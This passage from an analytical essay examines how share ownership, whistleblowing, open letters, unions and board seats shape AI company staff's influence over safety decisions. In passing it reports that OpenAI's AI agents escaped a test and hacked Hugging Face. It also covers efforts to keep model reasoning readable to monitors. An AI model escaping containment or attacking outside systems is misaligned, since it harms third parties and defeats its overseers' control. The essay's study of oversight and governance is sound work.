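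The calculation changes if she has sold some of her shares or pledged them to charity. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic will give three times as much, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. The table uses the more generous offer and assumes that the company's contribution is also in shares.

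| What the engineer has done with her $5 million | Her loss from the delay | Her charities' loss | Value of her extra safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept all of it | $1,000,000 | None | $1,000 |
| Sold 45% | $550,000 | None | $1,000 |
| Pledged half, with a three-to-one match | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Pledged 80%, without a match | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000 |
| Sold everything | None | None | $1,000 |

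The engineer would have to sell all but $5,000 of her stock before the delay's benefit to her own safety outweighed her loss on the shares. If she sold all of it, she would vote for the delay even if she were purely selfish, but it would be worth only $1,000 to her.

A pledge moves most of the loss to her charities, and the match makes the total loss larger. If she cares about those charities as much as about her own bank balance, she has more reason to oppose the delay than before she pledged. But she should still support it if she works through the numbers. The best health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so their $2 million would save about 400 people, while the delay would save 800,000.

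A pledge to donate shares is less firm than a sale. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the terms of the pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until a charity has received the shares and sold them, its income depends on Anthropic's growth.

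Lichtenberg notes that each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the listing price, so the founder would still lose far more from a delay than most of the company's engineers would.

### Would she believe the risk estimate?

The engineer would lose $1 million to save 800,000 people, or $1.25 per life, and hardly anyone would openly refuse to pay that. If she votes against the delay, it is more likely because she doubts the 0.1-point figure. Nobody can measure it precisely, and she would be $1 million better off if it were zero.

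Experiments show how easily money affects a judgement of this kind. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, gave all participants the same papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement in pairs for cash. Each person also guessed what the judge had awarded. When participants knew their side before reading the papers, the two sides' guesses were further apart and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their side only afterwards.

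An AI developer could apply this by asking staff to vote on a safety threshold before anyone knows which model will fail it, because once a model has failed, everyone knows what the delay will cost.

Voting also puts less of the engineer's money at risk than most ways of objecting. If 5,000 people vote, her own vote will almost never decide the result, and that small probability reduces her expected financial loss in the same proportion as the expected benefit to everyone else. She can therefore follow her conscience at very little financial risk. Someone who resigns in protest loses her unvested shares whether or not the company changes course.

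The 20% fall is the least certain number in the example. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic's safeguards against the theft of its models delayed its training of a frontier model by more than a month. Investors still paid more than the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic had first proposed, even though its prospectus disclosed the delay. The share price fell 13% between the opening and the close on the first day of trading, without any safety delay.

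A six-month delay could be much more serious. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to infrastructure, which it would presumably have to pay for during the delay. Mowshowitz takes the company's filing to mean that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If investors agree, much of the value of employees' shares depends on AI improving AI, the development that cautious people most want to slow.

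### Studies of options, shares and votes

In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied American companies accused of misreporting their finances. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees during the misreporting. Among them, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

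The researchers interpret this as managers giving staff a reason to stay quiet, since employees with options lose money when bad news brings down the share price. The study cannot completely rule out other explanations. A company with inflated profits may be hiring quickly and granting more options anyway, and its staff may have fewer grievances. But the pattern is worrying for a plan that relies on employees to reveal what management would rather hide.

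Money can also encourage people to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where a whistleblower can claim part of what the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. The size of the gap suggests that rewards matter, although healthcare fraud may also be easier for employees to see.

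Two studies from 2015 link employees' stock options to more risk-taking and their shares to less. In *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation*, Xin Chang and colleagues found that companies granting more options to ordinary staff were more innovative, which they attribute mainly to the risk-taking that options encourage. This effect was weaker where employees owned more shares. In *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, Francesco Bova and colleagues found that companies whose ordinary employees owned more stock tended to take less risk. An employee whose salary and savings both depend on one company has good reason to want it to be stable.

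In *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck compared listed American companies in which employees controlled at least 5% of the votes with other listed companies. The companies with employee voting blocks took fewer risks, invested less in long-term assets, grew more slowly and created fewer jobs. The researchers conclude that workers used their votes to protect their pay and jobs at other shareholders' expense. These findings too are correlations, and some companies had given staff shares because they were already in trouble or wanted to fend off a takeover.

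Shares make employees cautious in some studies and complicit in another, but much of this apparent conflict comes from what each study counts as risk. Bova and Faleye and their colleagues mostly measured business risks, which can threaten employees' savings or jobs. Call and his colleagues studied the silence of people whose company had already done something wrong. An employee with most of her wealth in one company might oppose a reckless acquisition and also keep quiet about a fraud, because both choices protect the share price.

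Like whistleblowing, a safety delay at an AI developer would require staff to accept a definite drop in the value of their shares to prevent harm mostly to other people. The finding that employee shareholders dislike business risk is therefore weak evidence that they would vote for a delay, unless they thought the model might also ruin the company.

Faleye and colleagues' explanation also fits AI staff less well. If employees own 10% of a company, raising their pay by a dollar costs them 10 cents as shareholders, so they will usually vote for the raise. Wages probably mattered far more than shares to employees at many of the companies in that study, but at Anthropic the average award at the listing price equals more than 100 years of a $400,000 salary. Its staff might well still vote for higher pay, as ordinary workers would, but vote like shareholders on almost everything else.

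### United Airlines

United Airlines combined employee ownership with board seats in July 1994. Its pilots, machinists and salaried staff gave up about $4.9 billion in pay and benefits over nearly six years in exchange for 55% of the company and three of the twelve board seats. The flight attendants did not join the plan.

United's employees held their shares in a retirement trust, and most could not sell them until they left the company. The unions still had considerable influence. They opposed promoting the company's president, John Edwardson, to chief executive, and he left in 1998.

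The arrangement seemed to work for several years, and the share price rose to about $100 in 1997. But by the time the pilots' contract came up for renewal in 2000, they had stopped receiving new shares and still felt the pay cuts. That summer many refused to work overtime, and United cancelled thousands of flights. The pilots won immediate raises of more than 20%. United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, with its shares worth about a dollar.

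The pilots' choice made financial sense. They owned roughly a quarter of the company, so an extra dollar of pay cost them about 25 cents as shareholders. The other owners, including the machinists and possibly the flight attendants' pension funds, paid the rest. Three staff directors on a board of twelve could not remove that incentive.

Employee ownership can't fairly be blamed for the bankruptcy. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and a recession had hurt every large American airline, and US Airways went bankrupt four months before United did. The case is also weak evidence about harm to outsiders, because the disputes were over pay and control. It does show that employees can own a majority of a company, sit on its board and still put their wages first.

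AI staff can sell their shares, unlike United's employees, who lost their retirement savings while the trust held the shares. An Anthropic employee who sells as much as the rules allow can move much of her money elsewhere by spring 2027, so she will have less to fear from both a safety delay and the company's failure.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also use equity to influence what staff say after they leave. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which most employees would have thought was already theirs.

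Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the safety-minded employees who left that April, refused to sign. He expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth, a loss The New York Times put at roughly $1.7 million. In the invented example, supporting a delay costs the engineer a fifth of her stock. Under these terms, an employee who left and then warned the public about the same model could lose all of their stock.

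Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do this. The documents also let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers. In a private company, excluding a former employee from these offers is nearly as strong a threat as cancelling her shares, because she may have no other way to sell them.

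Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would remove that clause from its exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI later said that current and former staff would be able to sell shares in tender offers on the same terms.

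The threat worked without OpenAI carrying it out. Former employees who had signed could not explain their silence, so neither their colleagues nor the public knew how many had something to say. A staff director who signed when she left would have been silenced in the same way, just when she was free of her duties to the board.

A stock market listing weakens this kind of control, because a company cannot easily stop a former employee from selling ordinary listed shares once any lock-up has ended. But a listing has no effect on unvested shares, which the company can still cancel by dismissing the employee who holds them. At Anthropic, most of the staff would risk losing a great deal of money this way.

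## What have AI staff pressed for since 2023, and with what result?

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares, Daniel Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them came from activities that were still legal.

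The signers wanted AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators. They also wanted protection for people who went public after internal complaints failed, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. OpenAI replied that staff could already raise concerns at question sessions with the board and at leaders' office hours, but these are not much use to someone who wants to stay anonymous.

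Only four of the signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. The company had 1,700 employees by that September, according to Mint's *Turning OpenAI into a real business is tearing it apart*, and four people are about 0.2% of that number. Platformer criticized the signers for giving few details of what OpenAI had done wrong, but part of their complaint was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking.

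California has since granted some of these requests. A state law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who work on catastrophic risks. It also forbids companies to punish those employees for reporting such dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist.

In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees asked state attorneys general to stop OpenAI from leaving its nonprofit's control. Fortune reports that the change needed approval in both California and Delaware, so these officials could refuse permission. The next month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Charities and labour groups had also lobbied California's attorney general, so the decision can't be attributed to the former employees alone.

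### Military contracts and the DeepMind union vote

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI then published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which they asked their own leaders to refuse too.

Lee (2026) counted 176 signers at Google and 47 at OpenAI on the first Friday. The total later reached about 1,000, including more than 100 at OpenAI, but Google alone had about 187,000 employees. The organisers checked that signers worked at the two companies and let them stay anonymous. About half of the early signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

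Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's two limits, Futurism reports, so their demands went little further than his own stated position. OpenAI and Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use their models in classified work for "any lawful use". Before Google signed, more than 600 of its employees had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work.

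Google had listened to its staff on a similar question before. After widespread opposition from employees, it did not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2019. Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Palantir took over the work, and that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after they protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Signing an anonymous letter is much less risky for employees than such a protest, but companies can ignore it more easily.

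In early May 2026 DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. The employees who gave The Guardian their reasons cited the Pentagon deal and the use of Google's technology in the Gaza war, not pay. A year earlier, the Financial Times had reported that about 300 of DeepMind's roughly 2,000 British staff were trying to join a union. So the campaign probably involved a much larger share of the workforce than the letters did, though still a minority when it began.

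The vote did not stop the Pentagon deal, and British law would give the union little help in stopping another. A union that wins legal recognition can make the employer negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers. Like a German works council, it would have most power over the matters that least affect people outside the company.

Other technology workers have organised mainly to protect themselves. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a petition by more than 1,600 Meta employees against software that recorded their computer use to train AI. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. At Google, the Alphabet Workers Union is campaigning for job security, and one member told Bansal that "more powerful demands" could follow once the company had settled how it would treat their jobs.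 A union at an AI developer would not necessarily put safety first, though DeepMind's seems to.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to work out ways to slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) stresses that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

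Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Engineers at either company who signed were agreeing with their employer, and neither company had to give anything up unless governments acted.

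The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff would oppose their own company. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies could simply stop. The signers had anticipated this and wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. That may be true, but it also lets an employee support a slowdown in principle while opposing every delay at her own company.

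Signing the letter took more independence at Meta. On the day it appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival laboratories for talking about AI with too much "doom". Meta's chief scientist had just signed it.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the letter's wording because people could sign it without agreeing on when to slow down or how likely AI is to kill everyone. That helped the organisers collect senior names, but it makes the signatures harder to interpret. One OpenAI signer, Leo Gao, believes humanity must slow the race to survive. Another, who posts as viemccoy, wrote that he was not in favour of stopping and would fight a permanent pause. The two might well vote differently on a six-month delay.

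### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

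If Coxon is right about Anthropic, staff directors could know exactly how dangerous a model was and still vote to build it. But his description is only one departing employee's opinion.

Many colleagues agreed with him. One wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026). The article, republished from The New York Times, is based on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies. Six of them said staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

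These employees went further than the July letter because they wanted their own companies to pause. They also put their careers at some risk by speaking under their own names. Coxon gave up his job, and presumably any unvested shares, ten weeks before Anthropic's listing.

The executives responded within days. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Both companies also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as employees, except to the designs of its models.

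Outside evaluators are a real concession, but Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit for them. He said the Hugging Face attack had increased his fears, and it had alarmed executives too. OpenAI had already paused some training after the attack, without any staff vote or petition. Altman's offer to slow down depended on what his rivals did, so it didn't commit OpenAI to slowing down alone.

### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

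On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had been trying to preserve one of the main ways of checking what an AI model is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Some new designs would do more of this reasoning inside the network, where people can't easily read it.

Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He says he discussed the similar proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

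Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the inquiry that followed. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigators looking for the source of the leak asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings.

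The researchers describe three different explanations, according to the Journal's report and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
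| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported the sensitive email she opened by mistake |

On 8 October, the fired OpenAI safety researchers published a letter to the company's leadership. They denied leaking to The Information and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to ensure that people could still monitor its most advanced models, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

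OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day. In their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information. They also claimed to have found a serious breach of trust that was not mentioned in the letter, but gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

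The public evidence does not settle who is right. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks OpenAI's reasons were weak and probably a pretext, partly because they differed so much for three people fired at the same time. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The Information. But an employee can break a confidentiality rule without talking to a reporter, and only OpenAI has seen everything its investigators found. Model designs are also among its most valuable secrets, so it would have had reason to investigate even if the suspects had never mentioned safety.

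OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the three that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping models open to monitoring. The dispute was therefore largely about who may discuss these matters with outsiders. Employees who want to comply need to know what the rules allow, and Korbak says some former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations at all.

An elected staff body could have helped here without any say over AI models. With a German works council, for example, someone the staff trusted would have heard the case against the researchers before they lost their jobs, though the council could not have forced OpenAI to keep them.

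### The case for organising without a recognised union

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that AI staff who stay at their companies should organise. He does not expect them to seek formal recognition as a union. Recognition would require a majority in a secret ballot. The company would then have to bargain with them, but the law would limit how far the union could campaign on causes outside the workplace.

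He recommends a much looser group, which employees could call a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. America's main labour law, the National Labor Relations Act, protects "concerted activity", which can involve as few as two employees acting together over their working conditions. A company may not fire them for belonging to such a group or planning demands together.

Several safety demands, such as protection for whistleblowers or more staff for a safety team, are also workplace demands. Alexander thinks the best issue to start with is AI that can do AI research, because it would threaten the researchers' own jobs as well as everyone's safety. That issue might attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction.

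He concedes that the law would not treat every danger to the world as a workplace issue. He doubts that a court would treat even a catastrophe that killed everyone as a matter of working conditions at OpenAI, because the harm would be no greater there than anywhere else. Staff could still strike over such a danger, but the company could lawfully fire them for it. Even when a strike concerns working conditions, a company can hire permanent replacements.

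Alexander is relaxed about these limits because he thinks, as the Brookings commentary argues, that companies cannot easily replace their best researchers. He expects that if a dozen threatened to walk out, the company would negotiate whether or not the law required it.

He also hopes staff could solve the problem of competition between companies. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a model that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so needs to write down less of its reasoning. The researchers might refuse, and Altman might reply that Anthropic would build one first. The OpenAI researchers could then ask Anthropic's staff to promise to strike if their company tried. Neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first, although Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek still could.

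Companies that made such a deal themselves might break competition law, which treats agreements between workers more leniently. Alexander admits his example may be only borderline legal, especially if executives were quietly behind it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) that a union loses its exemption from competition law when it combines with employers to restrain trade. Alexander would welcome borderline cases anyway, because the courts might take longer to decide them than AI companies need to build human-level AI, though engineers who could be sued may disagree.

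The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is already trying some of this. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and encouraged staff who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. The coalition wants stronger safeguards and wants to help staff hold companies to their safety commitments. Alexander writes that it supports employees who want to organise and is studying other models. The coalition is too new to have much of a record.

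### Objections to the plan

American labour law may protect fewer AI staff than Alexander suggests. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors and managers, which could leave out senior researchers who lead teams, even though they may be the hardest to replace. It also gives little protection to employees who only criticise their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but didn't mention their dispute over working conditions. AI staff who handed out a leaflet calling a new model dangerous could be unprotected for the same reason.

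The October firings also suggest that scarce skills do not always protect people. Alexander could fairly answer that OpenAI dismissed three researchers, not the dozens he wants to organise, and that a union might have made the company more careful. But the first few people to join one at Anthropic would be risking a great deal of unvested stock.

Recruiting members over job losses could also change what the group wants. A company might settle a dispute about AI replacing researchers by promising them five years' pay. This would satisfy employees who had joined to protect their income, but the company could still automate its research just as quickly.

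A strong staff organisation would not necessarily favour caution. Staff used the same threat to bring Altman back in 2023. Alexander suggests that a staff group could make a company's safety promises more credible by protesting when the company broke them, but a group elected by employees who wanted faster progress could just as easily object to the company keeping its promises.

### Will staff lose their bargaining power?

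Alexander and Lovely both think that researchers should act soon, while companies still need their work. Alexander thinks self-improving AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Lovely makes the same argument about everyone else, whose bargaining power he expects to disappear later.

Ordinary programmers may already have lost some of their leverage. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher whom Bansal interviewed, says that layoffs since late 2022 and the promise of automation have left technology workers feeling much less secure than they did five or ten years ago.

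Top researchers may not lose their bargaining power gradually. If building a model takes ten kinds of essential work and AI can do eight, the people who do the other two can still stop the project by walking out, and there may be fewer of them to organise. Their power could hold up, or even grow, until AI can do the last two as well, at which point a strike would do the company almost no harm.

The amount of work AI already does is therefore a poor guide to how much power researchers still have. Axios reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code by June 2026. Yet Anthropic was still giving its staff enormous share awards, which suggests that it badly needed people to do what Claude could not.

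Staff also have influence that does not depend on being hard to replace. Anthropic could presumably manage without Coxon's research, but it could not easily ignore the publicity when he left. Wiblin thinks companies respond to internal critics because they fear staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit and keep people. That fear should fade as companies need fewer recruits. But an employee who has seen a dangerous test result can still embarrass the company by revealing it, even if AI could do her job.

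### The median employee and the committed minority

The best-supported letter since 2023 drew a much smaller share of staff than the letter demanding Altman's return. Mowshowitz reproduces a count for "Pacing the Frontier" by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Letter | Signers still employed there | Approximate workforce | Share |
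| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for Altman's return, OpenAI, 2023 | 747 | 770 | 97% |
| Right to Warn, OpenAI, 2024 | 4 | 1,700 | 0.2% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, Google, 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 187,000 | 0.5% |
| Pacing the Frontier, Anthropic, 2026 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| Pacing the Frontier, OpenAI, 2026 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier, Google and DeepMind, 2026 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

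These percentages don't measure support. Most of Google's 187,000 employees have little to do with AI, and some people may never have received an invitation to sign. The July letter's organisers seem to have focused on senior staff. Others may agree with a letter but dislike signing things or worry about their careers.

Still, more than 90% of Anthropic's employees had not signed a letter that their chief executive signed. The simplest explanation is that most employees, like most people, do not take public positions on policy, even when doing so is safe. Fear of the company is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff did sign a letter in 2023, when their jobs and a share sale were at stake.

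No representative poll of staff at the leading AI companies seems to be public. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) comes closest, with a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Almost all of them agreed that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and it is much easier to agree that a company should run a test than to vote to act on a bad result.

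The record therefore shows a committed minority that is willing to speak out, and sometimes to give up a job, over safety. It shows little about the median employee, who may be privately worried, as Coxon says many of his colleagues were, or may trust managers and want to get on with work. A secret ballot would measure staff opinion much better than a petition.

The minority could also matter more in an election than its size suggests. If all 546 of Anthropic's July signers voted in a staff election and only 30% of their colleagues did, the signers would cast about 27% of the votes. In a proportional election for three seats, slightly more than a quarter of the votes guarantees a seat, so the signers could elect one director by voting together. If only one seat were open, they would need allies, and the other voters could easily defeat them by agreeing on a candidate.

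## How could staff votes be built into an American AI developer?

Even a well-organised minority of AI staff cannot elect a director unless the board has a seat for staff to fill. Creating one would take either the consent of the people who control the board or a new law.

### Who could create the seat?

A company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, can create a class of shares whose holders elect one or more directors. Anthropic already uses such classes for its founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A staff class could give every employee one share that pays nothing and lapses when they leave.

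Under Delaware law, the board must propose this change, and shareholders with a majority of the votes must approve it. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the votes, so they could normally approve it alone. But a class of shareholders votes separately on any change that weakens its rights, so the founders would need the trustees' consent to give staff one of the Trust's seats. Enlarging the board would be easier. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, so on a board of nine it would choose five, and the founders and staff could share the other four.

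Anthropic could have created a staff share class more easily before its listing, because Nasdaq restricts new share classes that disproportionately reduce the voting rights of existing public shareholders. Anthropic could argue, however, that those shareholders already have little influence over its board elections. OpenAI is still private and could create a staff class before it lists. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have enough votes to approve one.

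It would be quicker for a body that already appoints directors to appoint someone the staff have elected. The OpenAI Foundation could do this by board resolution, and Anthropic's trustees could fill one of their seats this way, in both cases without investors' approval. But next time they could appoint someone the staff hadn't elected. They would also probably insist on a right to reject a winner they considered unsuitable, and management might press them to use it.

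A company could also sign a contract with an employees' association, promising to nominate the winner of a staff election or to seek the association's consent before certain releases. In 2024 Delaware amended its law to allow companies to make such promises to shareholders, so the association should own at least one share. To secure a board seat, the Foundation, the Trust or the founders would also have to sign, because they would still choose the directors. The contract should also let a court stop a release that breaks it, since employees would struggle to prove a financial loss from harm to other people.

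The last route is a statute. A federal one, such as Senator Warren's bill, would have to pass both houses of Congress and would normally need the president's signature. In *Lifting Labor's Voice*, Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2022) argue that the bill's federal charter is unnecessary because Congress could instead require large companies to become public benefit corporations under state law. OpenAI and Anthropic are already public benefit corporations.

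Delaware could require staff votes at companies incorporated there, but they might reincorporate in another state. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, would face the objection that the state where a company is incorporated governs how it elects directors. A state could instead offer an incentive. Dammann describes a proposal by Brett McDonnell and Matthew Bodie to give companies more flexible employment rules if they adopt codetermination. That incentive would probably be too weak to persuade a company that pays its engineers millions.

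### What happened to Ginkgo's employee shares?

Ginkgo Bioworks tried a separate class of shares for staff when it went public in 2021. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the company told investors that only employees and directors could acquire and hold them. The Collective Intelligence Project expected employees to gain majority control of the board over time.

On paper, they held a majority of the votes. Class B carried about 78% of all votes in August 2022, according to share counts published by Ginkgo Bioworks (2022). By April 2026 the figure had fallen to about 63%, probably in part because employees had sold shares or left during the restructuring that began in 2024.

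But most of those votes belonged to the founders. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that Jason Kelly, Austin Che, and the married couple Reshma Shetty and Bartholomew Canton together held about 91% of Class B. The other Class B holders together had about 6% of the company's votes. Class B holders also elect a quarter of the directors on their own, and the two candidates for those seats in 2026 were Kelly, the chief executive, and Shetty, the president.

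Ginkgo's rules treated founders as employees and counted votes by share, so the share class meant for staff strengthened the people already in charge. Anthropic's co-founders cannot hold its Class E shares, so founders could not use that class to add to their power. If Anthropic ever let Class E elect a director, it could give each employee one vote instead of counting votes by share.

### Why a company-run works council may be illegal

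In the 1920s and early 1930s, many American employers set up staff committees that they controlled, to keep independent unions out. Congress responded in 1935 with section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act. It forbids an employer to dominate, interfere with or financially support a "labor organization", which the Act defines to include any employee committee that deals with the employer about pay, hours, grievances or other working conditions.

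Electromation, a manufacturer in Indiana, broke this rule even though it had no union to undermine. Its managers set up committees with employees to discuss matters such as absences, bonuses and smoking. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the company dominated the committees because it had chosen their subjects and paid employees for attending. The Board ordered the company to disband them.

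Strine and colleagues cite Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the labour board, who concluded that a European-style works council would also break the rule. She thought Congress should authorise any experiments. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax the rule, but President Clinton vetoed it.

Section 8(a)(2) might give an AI developer more freedom if its council dealt only with the safety of its models, since a decision to release a model is not ordinarily a working condition. The council would have to refuse to discuss overtime before a launch, staffing of the safety team or punishments for leaks. The law may therefore allow a council to deal with model safety, which German works councils do not cover, but restrict it on the subjects where German councils have the most experience.

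Giving a council real power may also be legally safer than asking for its advice. In 2001 the labour board allowed staff committees at a Crown Cork & Seal factory because they made decisions themselves instead of sending proposals for management to accept or reject. By that reasoning, a company might face less legal risk if it let a staff committee decide whether a model had passed a safety test. But nobody has tested this at an AI developer, and the board's rulings change as presidents replace its members. Employees can avoid the problem by setting up and paying for their own council.

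Strine and colleagues suggest working through the company's board instead, by turning the committee that sets executives' pay into a "workforce committee" with at least one staff director. The committee would survey employees, hold forums and protect employees who spoke up from retaliation. It could later experiment with works councils if Congress permitted it.

They suggest that a stock exchange could require such a committee, noting that Nasdaq had just adopted rules on board diversity. That looks less likely now because a federal appeals court struck down those rules in December 2024.

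### Three weaker options from Britain

Since 2018 the UK Corporate Governance Code has asked companies with a main listing in London to choose at least one of three ways of hearing from their workforce, or explain what they do instead.

- The board can appoint a director from the workforce. She has a full vote, but the code does not require employees to elect her.
- A formal advisory panel can bring employees' views to the board but has no vote.
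- The board can ask one of its existing outside directors to listen to employees and report back.

Few companies have appointed a worker director. Many more have asked an existing director to listen to staff, no doubt because this costs little and leaves control of the board unchanged.

British company law also requires directors to consider employees' interests. But *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several common-law countries, finds that employees have very little ability to enforce such duties.

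An American AI developer could copy any of these options without changing its certificate. A designated director would probably be the easiest to reconcile with section 8(a)(2), as long as she listened to individual employees and did not negotiate with a committee. She could meet safety researchers without their managers and tell the board what they said. That might have helped in 2022, when Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. These meetings would help much less if the directors already knew about a danger and most of them wanted to proceed.

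### Votes on a board of nine

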